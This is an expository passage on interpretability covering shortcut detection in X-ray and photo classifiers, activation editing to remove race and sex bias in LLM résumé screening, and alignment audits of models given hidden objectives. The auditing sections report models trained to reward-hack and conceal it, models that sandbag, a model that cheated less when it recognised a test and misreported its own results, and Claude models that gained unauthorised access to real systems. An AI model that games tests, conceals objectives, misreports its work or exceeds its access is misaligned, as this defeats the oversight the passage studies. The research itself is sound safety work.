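Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Even without a warning, the heat maps lowered the faulty model's median rating by one point, but the resulting 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop anyone from using the model. TCAV's success also depended on the researchers knowing about the shortcut, so that they could include it among the concepts.

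### Sorting thousands of heat maps

An engineer who reads only a few maps may overlook a shortcut. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a program that sorts the maps for a whole dataset. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

Their maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output score and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed, until every pixel has a score. The sorting method, spectral relevance analysis, then works as follows:

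1. Compute a heat map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common small size.
3. Group maps with similar patterns by spectral clustering, which links each map to those most like it and looks for sets with few links between them.
4. Use the gaps between successive eigenvalues, numbers that describe how well the groups separate, to pick out classes with clearly distinct groups for a person to examine.

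They tried it on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One older type of classifier recognised horses well, and its maps fell into four groups. The evidence was the horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and a photographer's source tag at the bottom of the picture in the remaining two. The tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs. Cutting it out greatly weakened the prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

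The researchers had first seen the tag by reading single heat maps, but the sorting program found a second shortcut that they had missed when inspecting maps for all 20 classes of a neural network. It found a distinct group of aeroplane maps in which the evidence lay along the borders. Software had filled in the edges of the photographs to make them square, and for aeroplanes this usually added a strip of plain blue sky. Changing how the software filled the edges strongly affected the predictions.

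In these examples, explanations revealed the fault before any outside test did. The classifiers had excellent scores on held-out photographs, and many researchers had used the collection without noticing the tag. But both shortcuts had a fixed place in the picture. Clues spread over the whole image, like those that identified the NIH, might not form a separate group of maps. Someone also has to recognise that a group shows a fault, which is easier with a tag on a Ferrari than with a faint shadow on a lung.

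### Removing shortcuts, and looking for them in newer models

Once engineers know about a shortcut, they can train a network not to use it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this with the direction of the X-ray beam. Technicians often X-ray very ill patients in bed, from the front, so the direction is a clue to how ill someone is. In this kind of adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the direction from the detector's internal features, and the detector learns to make that prediction fail. The resulting detector was more accurate at outside hospitals than an ordinary one. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares methods with a similar aim, which try to separate a network's information about disease from its information about things like scanners. All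 such methods require someone to identify the shortcut first.

*RoentMod* (2025) finds and removes shortcuts by editing images, much as DeGrave and colleagues did by hand. It is a generative model that makes realistic changes to a chest X-ray, such as adding a disease. Many publicly available models that detect several diseases at once used signs of one disease as evidence for another. So did foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Adding edited X-rays to the training data removed this shortcut. The approach tests the model's behaviour directly, so it doesn't depend on a faithful heat map.

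Pedersen and colleagues examined MedCLIP, a foundation model trained on chest X-rays and medical reports. They attached 17 probes to its image network, each a simple classifier that predicts the diagnosis from one layer, and measured the probes' confidence. Earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts had shown that confidence jumps in late layers when the shortcut is a small object, and in early layers when it is noise across the image. For collapsed lungs, confidence rose in MedCLIP's late layers, as expected if the network used chest drains as a shortcut. For Spanish X-rays from two makes of scanner, confidence rose in the early layers.

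The evidence for shortcuts is weak. Confidence rose for patients with a collapsed lung whether or not they had a drain, which could mean that the late layers recognise the disease. One scanner group contained only four patients with a collapsed lung. The final probe's AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than the earlier network's 0.940 and 0.770. That comparison may be inaccurate, because another network had supplied the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five of the X-rays themselves, and three that that labelling network had marked as having no drain clearly showed one.

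## Language models that screen job applicants: removing bias from inside

Engineers had to discover that models were using snow, header words and hospital tokens as shortcuts, but in hiring they know beforehand that some facts, above all race and sex, should make no difference. Many employers now use large language models to screen applications. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software to almost all of the 500 largest American companies, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

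An employer can tell a model to ignore applicants' race and sex, or an engineer can change the model's internal numbers so that race and sex no longer affect its decision. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) compares the two approaches.

### Identical résumés, different names

Economists test human employers for discrimination by sending out pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Karvonen and Marks did the same with language models. They used more than a hundred real résumés of IT workers and made versions of each with a Black or White name and male or female pronouns, such as "Tamika Williams (She/her)" or "Todd Baker (He/him)". The model decided whether to interview each applicant. Since the rest of the résumé stayed the same, a difference in interview rates between the versions could not come from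 qualifications.

Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. One was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal, another firmly prohibited favouring or disfavouring any group, a third told the model to check its assumptions, and the last was a long statement of fairness principles. In a simple test, these instructions seemed to be enough. The gap between Black and White versions, averaged over the four instructions, was below 2 percentage points for all four open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download.

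The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for the open-weight model Mistral Small 24B rose from 1.9 points to 11.6. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were usually smaller. Meta's page included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but deleting them made little difference. Details about General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

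Asking the commercial models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering reduced the average racial gap to less than 4 points. But also telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates raised the gap above 7 points for Gemini and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in this test. GPT-4o's racial gap grew only slightly, but its gap in favour of women doubled to 7.8 points. A gap of a given size also matters more when selection is strict. With one of the instructions, GPT-4o accepted 6.3% of the White versions and 12.6% of the Black ones, so a 6.3-point gap doubled an applicant's chances.

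No instruction worked for every model. Mistral's racial gap was 4 points under the instruction that ruled out discrimination in either direction, compared with 13 to 15 points under the other three instructions. Gemini's gap was 11 points under the instruction that worked best for Mistral. Every prompt included an instruction, so the experiment didn't measure how large the gaps would have been without one.

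### Does every model favour the same applicants?

Human employers have tended to favour White applicants. In a field experiment at 108 large American companies, the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for White names than for Black names. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on 14 language models, giving each 24,024 pairs of profiles and no instruction to avoid bias. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. All the models from 2024 or later either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues did not examine how the models were trained, but they suspect that developers first overcorrected the original bias and then improved their corrections.

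The direction of the bias also depends on the task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. All five gave the male versions higher salaries, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average. Part of this difference came from wording, since the male versions used words like "decisive" and the female versions used words like "empathetic". When the descriptions were identical, in a test on 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronoun still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. An employer who corrects a model's interview decisions by adding a few points for men could therefore make its salary estimates worse.

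### Colleges that reveal race

Karvonen and Marks tested whether the obvious remedy, removing names from résumés, is enough to prevent bias. They replaced the names with a line about membership of a college's alumni technology network. Half the versions named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and half named Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. Both pairs of colleges are in the same two cities and have broadly comparable academic standing. When the prompt included details about Meta, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B favoured the historically Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points.

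A college can signal things other than race, such as prestige and subject strengths, so this gap alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race. The internal edit provides better evidence, because it nearly closed the gap even though the researchers built it from examples that had nothing to do with colleges.

Reading the models' reasons would not have exposed the problem. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning by keyword and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or sex as a factor, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. It praised one applicant's 20 years of experience and rejected the same résumé under another name, partly for its format. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on these résumés and found gaps of about 3 to 5 points in the same directions. The models'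 reasoning did not mention these gaps, although Grok 4.1 Fast often brought up demographics.

### Moving activations to the midpoint

Each layer of a language model represents each token in a prompt (a word or part of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers called an activation. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, with points farther along a direction representing the concept more strongly. Karvonen and Marks looked for directions for race and sex, then used a method called affine concept editing to make every applicant's activations neutral along them.

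They took the directions from a set of invented decision scenarios that researchers at Anthropic had published in 2023, not from the résumés. For each layer and each attribute, the method has four steps:

1. Run the model on scenarios about each of two groups, such as Black and White people, and average the activations to get r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by its standard deviation σ, and scale the whole list to length 1. This gives the direction u:

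 d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + ε), u = d / ‖d‖

3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint:

 b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

4. When the model screens an applicant, shift each activation v along u until it lies at the midpoint:

 v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products. The edit applies the last correction for race and for sex at every token in every layer. Dividing by σ reduces the influence of numbers that vary widely for other reasons. If the groups differ by 4 on a number with a standard deviation of 20 and by 1 on a number with a standard deviation of 1, the second difference counts five times as much.

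Suppose, to take an invented example, that activations have only two numbers and that u = (1, 0), so the first number records race. The group averages lie at 3 and 1, which puts the midpoint at 2. An applicant whose activation is (2.8, 5) is 0.8 above it, so the edit gives

(2.8, 5) − 0.8 × (1, 0) = (2, 5)

An applicant from the other group at (1.1, 5) also moves to (2, 5). The model can no longer tell the two applicants apart, and the second number, which might record experience, is unchanged.

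The edit leaves experience unchanged in this example because the directions for race and experience are at right angles. If the direction for experience were (0.6, 0.8), the edit would also lower the first applicant's experience from 5.68 to 5.2. Setting the first number to zero would cause a bigger disturbance, because neither group's value is normally near zero. Karvonen and Marks tried this simpler edit and found that it worked on some models but left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers.

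The edit does not remove all information about race. Dividing by σ turns u slightly away from the line between the two averages, so some of the difference between the groups can remain in other directions. The aim was to stop race and sex from affecting decisions, and a model can still represent what the words mean.

### What the edit achieved and what it cost

The table shows results for the four open-weight models. Gaps are in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive gaps favour Black candidates and negative gaps favour White ones. The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, to check for damage to the models' other abilities.

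| Model | Gap in simple test | Gap with Meta details | Gap with Meta details, after edit | MMLU before edit | MMLU after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 73.19% | 69.48% |

Across all the tests, the remaining race and sex gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on prompts that combined General Motors with strict selection, and it reduced the gaps between colleges to about 2 points or less. Directions from simple invented scenarios therefore carried over to real résumés, different companies and clues other than names. According to Lee and colleagues, many findings about models' internals don't lead to a fix like this one.

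However, the limit of 2.5 points applies to averages over the four instructions, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel out, and an employer would use only one instruction. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points with the instruction to check assumptions and men by 3.2 points with the long statement of principles. Before the edit, it had favoured women with both, by 3.6 and 0.5 points respectively. Each rate comes from only about 220 applications, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but an employer should still test the exact prompt it plans to use.

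The edit also changed how many people got interviews. In the simple test, acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, and Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. The removal of bias can't be the whole explanation, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to it. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White versions and 59% of Black ones. Afterward, it accepted 67% of both. If the edit had only removed one group's advantage, the common rate should have ended up between 48% and 59%. The edit seems to have made Gemma-3 12B more lenient in general, and Mistral stricter.

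Karvonen and Marks also tried to predict which models would become biased by inspecting them. They used sparse autoencoders to look for concepts related to race and sex that influenced a model's decisions in the simple test, where its behaviour still looked fair. Models with more of these concepts tended to show larger gaps in the realistic test, but the sample was small, and attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results. As with the X-ray models, testing under new conditions revealed the fault first, and looking inside the model then helped to repair it.

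### An edit that transferred poorly

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with a similar idea in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They had two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, decide on invented university and job applications. Each application listed a few qualifications and a name that suggested an Asian, Black, Latino or White applicant. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names to university and 50% of those with Black names.

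Fairness instructions failed even in a simple setting. Gemma's hiring bias more than doubled when it was told not to discriminate, and other instructions made it reject everyone. LLaMA often accepted nearly everyone. A model that rejects everyone treats all races equally, so Nguyen and Tan also tracked acceptance rates.

The researchers measured bias by giving the model the same qualifications with names from all four groups. They counted each yes as 1 and each no as 0, took the standard deviation of the four decisions, averaged it over many profiles and multiplied by 100. The score is 0 if race never changes the decision and 50 if the model always accepts two groups and rejects the other two.

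To find where a model represented race, they searched for a subspace, a set of directions that together carry the information. They replaced the part of one applicant's activation that lay in the subspace with the same part from another applicant:

H(t)′ = P⊥H(t) + P H(s)

H(t) is the activation for the applicant under consideration, and H(s) is the activation for the other applicant. P keeps only the part in the subspace, and P⊥ keeps the rest. A training procedure adjusted the subspace until this swap changed decisions the same way as swapping the names. For Gemma, the subspace used 500 of the 2,048 dimensions, and the decisions matched in about 85% of test cases.

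Nguyen and Tan then gave all applicants the average value in this subspace. In admissions, Gemma's bias score fell by 57%, from 13.54 to 5.75, and in hiring it fell by 37%, from 8.55 to 5.31. LLaMA's fell by 32% in admissions, but the method failed in hiring. The subspace from admissions also reduced Gemma's bias in hiring, so it wasn't specific to one task. But when the researchers presented the profile as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, the edit cut the average acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%, and the bias score fell only because the model rejected almost everyone.

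Several differences could explain why Karvonen and Marks did better. Their models were four to more than ten times as large, and larger models may represent race more consistently. They edited one direction per attribute, while Nguyen and Tan replaced a quarter of Gemma's dimensions, which probably hold other information too. When Nguyen and Tan deleted 500 random dimensions, Gemma rejected every applicant. They also edited only the last token at one layer. Their subspace was trained on one prompt format, so it may have picked up features of that format. Karvonen and Marks averaged over all the tokens of many scenarios, which should cancel out such features.

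The two studies also measured bias differently. If a model accepts only the White version of ten résumés and only the Black version of ten others, the two groups get equally many interviews, so Karvonen and Marks's gap is zero. All 20 would count as biased under Nguyen and Tan's score. Some of the difference between "typically under 1%" and "reduced by 57%" may therefore come from the measures. Neither study tried both edits on the same model, so it is unclear which difference between the studies matters most.

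### Proxies and rival ideas of fairness

Making a model ignore a protected attribute is often called fairness through blindness. The usual objection is that other information can stand in for the attribute as a proxy, as height did for sex in the heart-attack model. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work on hiring tools with this problem, where omitting protected attributes from the inputs did not prevent unequal outcomes.

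An internal edit handles proxies for race better than removing names does, because it acts on what the model has inferred. If "Morehouse" moves an activation along the race direction, the edit moves it back. But if the model learned to score applicants higher or lower for a college, postcode or hobby without representing it as a sign of race, the edit has nothing to correct along that direction, and racial groups may still get different results.

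Whether to correct those differences depends on what counts as fair. Karvonen and Marks ask for equal treatment of identical résumés. Another standard is equal selection rates among real applicants, who may differ in experience or education. US regulators use a rough version of this standard, the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's as a warning sign. With the reminder about discrimination law, Mistral selected 29.7% of White versions and 44.1% of Black ones for interviews, a ratio of 67%. After the edit, the rates were 30.2% and 27.0%, a ratio of about 90%. These ratios come from identical résumés, though, and in a real pool where one group has less experience, even a model that treats identical résumés identically could fail the rule.

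Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, separate these cases by splitting the effect of race or sex on a résumé's score into parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

They count education level and years of experience as qualifications, and names and addresses as proxies. Suppose that women score 5 points lower than men on average, 3 because they have fewer years of experience and 2 because of their names. A perfect edit for sex would remove the 2 points. An employer could defend the other 3 under American law by showing that the job requires experience, but equal selection rates would require removing all 5. Someone who thinks that women have less experience because of earlier discrimination may want to remove all 5. Interpretability can help to measure the two parts, but not to decide which are acceptable. A degree from a historically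 Black college is hard to classify in this scheme because it is both a qualification and a sign of race.

Trying to erase an attribute completely can even create unequal treatment. *LEACE* (2023) changes activations as little as possible while giving two groups the same average, so that no weighted sum of the activations predicts the group better than guessing. He, Li and colleagues proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) that this conflicts with treating similar people alike whenever the attribute is correlated with what the model needs to predict.

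A hiring example shows why. Let a score computed from the activations average m₁ for qualified applicants and m₀ for unqualified ones, regardless of group. If a share π of a group is qualified, the group's average score is m₀ + π(m₁ − m₀). The averages of groups A and B therefore differ by

(π_A − π_B)(m₁ − m₀)

If equally qualified people get the same score in both groups, the groups' average scores are equal only if both have the same share of qualified people or if the score doesn't distinguish qualified from unqualified applicants. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified, and that qualified people score 10 and others 0. The averages are 6 and 4. Taking 1 point from everyone in A and giving 1 to everyone in B would equalise the averages, but a qualified person would then score 9 in A and 11 in B.

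He and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays. After LEACE had erased the presence of chest drains, drains were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They propose a version that equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis. Karvonen and Marks seem to have largely avoided the problem by using scenarios that paired the same text with different races and sexes, so neither was correlated with qualifications. An engineer who computed the directions from a company's past applicants would not have this protection.

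### Who can make the edit

The edit requires white-box access, which means being able to see and change a model's internal numbers, not just its inputs and outputs. So Karvonen and Marks could repair the four open-weight models but not GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, though the companies that own those models could try the same method. Employers who rent a commercial model can still test it with paired résumés, as Gao and colleagues did. They could also run each résumé under several names and average the answers, which would remove most of the effect of names but not the effect of colleges.

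The tests were also narrower than real hiring. They covered only IT jobs, two races and two sexes, and the prompts contained no detailed job description. Karvonen and Marks did not compare the edit with further training of the model, the most obvious alternative for anyone with white-box access.

### Bias in models that grade answers

Developers also use language models as judges to grade other models' answers and sometimes to supply feedback for training those models. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for directions behind seven kinds of bias in such judges. They kept an answer's content the same and changed something irrelevant, such as its length, the opinion of earlier reviewers or the social identity of its author. When they added a note linking the author to a disliked group, such as extremists, Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores by an average of 0.94 on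 a ten-point scale. A note that most reviewers had disliked the answer lowered the scores by 1.56.

Each kind of bias corresponded to about three to five directions in the model's later layers. Xu and colleagues tested the main one by steering, which adds a fixed multiple of a direction v to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv

With a positive α, the judge marked down ordinary answers as if they contained the irrelevant note. With a negative α, it gave answers with the note nearly their original scores. Random directions of the same length had at most a tenth of the effect. Xu and colleagues present this as a test of what causes the bias, not a way to remove it.

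The directions also helped predict which answers a judge would mark down unfairly. On three sets of questions not used to find the directions, the predictions had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that saw only the text. An engineer with white-box access could use these predictions to send doubtful grades to a person.

Steering is harder to use as a repair, as *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) found with language models that judge answers and prefer their own. Three of its four steering vectors reversed 97% of the biased votes, but the vectors also disturbed many correct ones, including votes for the judge's own answer when it was better. Part of the problem may be that steering pushes every activation equally far, whereas Karvonen and Marks's edit moves each one only as far as the midpoint. The tasks also differ, because an applicant's race should never change the decision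 on a given résumé, but a judge should sometimes prefer its own answer. An engineer can therefore safely set the model's representation of race to the same value for every applicant, while removing a judge's preference for its own answers altogether will make some of its grades worse.

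## A language model trained with a hidden objective: auditing before trust

Karvonen and Marks knew which faults they were looking for, but a company about to release a language model usually does not. Training may have taught the model to flatter users, cheat on tasks or pursue a goal nobody intended, and the model may not reveal this when asked. A systematic search for such faults is called an alignment audit. Anthropic carried one out before releasing its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025. But if an audit finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the auditors missed something.

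In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested auditors on a model with a known fault. One group trained the model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams tried to discover it without being told what it was. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what the developers want. Further training taught the model to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

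The study also introduced a way to uncover the hidden objective by talking to the model. A chat model learns what to hide when it writes as the assistant, so it may reveal the objective if an auditor makes it write the user's next message instead.

Four teams are too few to show which tools matter, and no team can play the same game twice. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore describes repeating the game with AI agents instead of people. The agents could chat with the model, inspect its internals and search its training data by meaning. Single agents found the objective in 13% of attempts, often failing because they stuck with an early guess. When another program pooled the findings of many agents, the success rate rose to 42%.

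Interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning. In one successful run, an agent using the interpretability tools came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. Researchers had followed up on heat maps in a similar way when they pasted a photographer's tag onto a picture of a Ferrari as a test. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, which may have inflated their results, and the agents sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways a person would not. For both reasons, they are an imperfect guide to which tools would help human auditors.

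### How a sparse autoencoder works

Auditors often use a sparse autoencoder to break a language model's activations into candidate concepts, called features. The method assumes that a model can represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, but that only a few of them are active at any one token. Engineers build and use one as follows:

1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and save the activations h from one layer.
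2. An encoder turns each activation into a much longer list f, which has one entry for each feature. It sets negative entries to zero: f = max(0, Wh + b).
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the activation by adding up directions dᵢ, each of length 1, in proportion to the entries: ĥ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ.
4. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make this total as small as possible:

 ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

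5. For each feature, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and writes a label, such as "criticism of government".

The first term in step 4 penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises large entries, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. An auditor can then give the model a prompt, list the strongest features at each token and look for labels that seem out of place. She can also search the labels for a worrying word and see which prompts activate those features.

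The penalty that makes the list short also distorts it. Suppose a concept has a strength of 2 and does not overlap with any other. If λ is 0.4, the total is smallest when the feature's entry is 1.8. With the same λ, a non-overlapping concept with a strength of 0.2 or less gets an entry of zero, so the auditor will not see that concept, although the language model may still use it.

Training can also merge concepts. Suppose two concepts lie at right angles, each with a strength of 1, and always occur together in the text. Two separate features would add 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum of entries. One feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds the activation equally well with an entry of √2, or about 1.41, and this smaller sum makes training more likely to produce the merged feature. The same problem arose in the Spanish translation example, where one unit might stand for "doctor" or "male". A feature's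 label comes from the passages someone happened to read, so it may be wrong on other text, as it was for the refusal feature that worked on chats but not on web text.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described sparse autoencoders as valuable. But a test with only one hidden objective cannot show whether they help an auditor more than conversation with the model does.

### Fifty-six models with planted faults

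Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One copy favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invented citations about AI safety, and another praised everything Anthropic researchers showed it while treating other users normally.

They taught each behaviour in two ways. The first used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second, inspired by Marks and colleagues, used no conversations to imitate, only 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the fictitious assistant had shown the behaviour. The copies often admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using two methods. The milder method showed a copy only good answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. The harsher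 one, called KTO, also showed it answers that admitted the behaviour and penalised them. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of concealing them.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it named ten possible behaviours, and the investigation counted as a success if any of them was right. For each tool, the researchers ran 16 investigations per model, 896 in total.

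The best tools were black-box, using only the target model's inputs and outputs. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of an answer and the target continues it. In text completion, the target continues raw text outside any conversation, and in user sampling, it writes the user's next message. These tools helped only when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them and ran them all.

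| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a prompt-writing model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a prompt-writing model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a prompt-writing model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without it | 34.5–35.0% |
| Record of an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering towards honesty, along a direction computed from honest and dishonest answers, was the only white-box tool in this table, and it did the most harm. The steered models produced false confessions of faults, and the agent wasted its effort on them.

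The other white-box tools did better, but only on some models. On models that learned from documents and received the milder concealment training, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that learned from conversations, they made little difference. On models with the harsher concealment training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. On the hardest models, which combined conversations with harsh concealment, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

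Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average, though they helped in one case. One document-trained model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16. Even here, the other tools did better. Prefilling and text completion, with a model writing the prompts, each succeeded in 15 runs. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain words, succeeded in 14.

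In another case, the agent failed to use the evidence the autoencoder provided. The target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the tests' expected answers. Features for the format of competitive programming problems were active, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Checking a guess against a feature is easier than arriving at the guess from a list of features. The husky experiment avoided the harder step because anyone who sees highlighted snow knows what to test next.

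The comparison doesn't establish how much interpretability can contribute, because the white-box tools were at a disadvantage. The autoencoder and the oracle read activations from the same 50 general prompts for every target, while the prompt-writing model produced new prompts and could follow hints from the agent. No white-box tool helped to find the model that flattered Anthropic researchers, probably because none of the general prompts triggered that behaviour. User sampling, which asks the model to write as a user, found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The autoencoder also came from the original Llama, so it would have no dedicated feature for a concept that only the later training created.

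These differences may explain why interpretability mattered more in Anthropic's replay of the original game. Those agents could combine inspection with a search of the training data, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not give their agents that data. An auditor outside the company would rarely have it. White-box access alone does not guarantee an advantage, but audits can fail without it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

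### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internals, while a fault that emerges over all of training may be spread more widely. An auditor in a game also knows there is something to find. And it is generous to count an audit as a success if any of ten guesses is correct, because the auditor of a real model would have to investigate all ten without knowing which, if any, was right.

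Audits have also found faults that nobody planted, mainly by looking at behaviour. One of Anthropic's agents, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found that Claude 4 models could drift into a state of "spiritual bliss". In a test with planted faults, the same agent found 7 of 10 by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to read.

More serious faults came to light in 2026. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which Anthropic discovered while preparing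 material for outside evaluators. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any, and found no other case as serious.

The faults therefore showed up in records of what the models had already done. Interpretability was then used to find out why, as with the COVID-19 detectors. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that Anthropic's interpretability team now spends much of its effort on them.

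### Models that recognise a test

In a behavioural audit, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, a problem that does not arise with X-ray models. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reported a quick experiment with Claude Fable 5.2, the general-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In a task that invited cheating, the model took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when one line was added to say that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

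The finding is tentative and comes from one artificial task. If it holds more widely, an auditor who makes the test too obvious will see only about a fifth of the cheating. The model also misreported the numbers in its own code, so convincingly that peralice at first thought the grader was raising false alarms.

Anthropic now uses interpretability to measure a model's awareness of being tested. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, which reports the model's safety tests, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit. A judge then rated the internal evidence of this awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

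These figures come from cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, which objects that the system card gives little information about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection seems right, because if the model behaved better in the 43% of transcripts than it would in real use, the audit was too favourable. Readers can't correct for this bias without knowing its size and direction. The judge's scores also can't be checked against known answers, because nobody planted the awareness and so nobody knows how often it was really there.

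Engineers could get the missing number by suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness, much as Karvonen and Marks suppressed those of race, and seeing whether it behaves worse. A method published in 2025 steers test-aware models to act as if they were in real use. The measurement would still depend on having found the right direction, and steering can produce side effects, such as the false confessions of the honesty-steered models.

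### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Developers use such evidence to judge whether a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. Four arguments support this claim. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each indicate that such misalignment is "unlikely", while its experience with deliberately adversarial training and a review of how it trained the current models each indicate that it is "somewhat unlikely".

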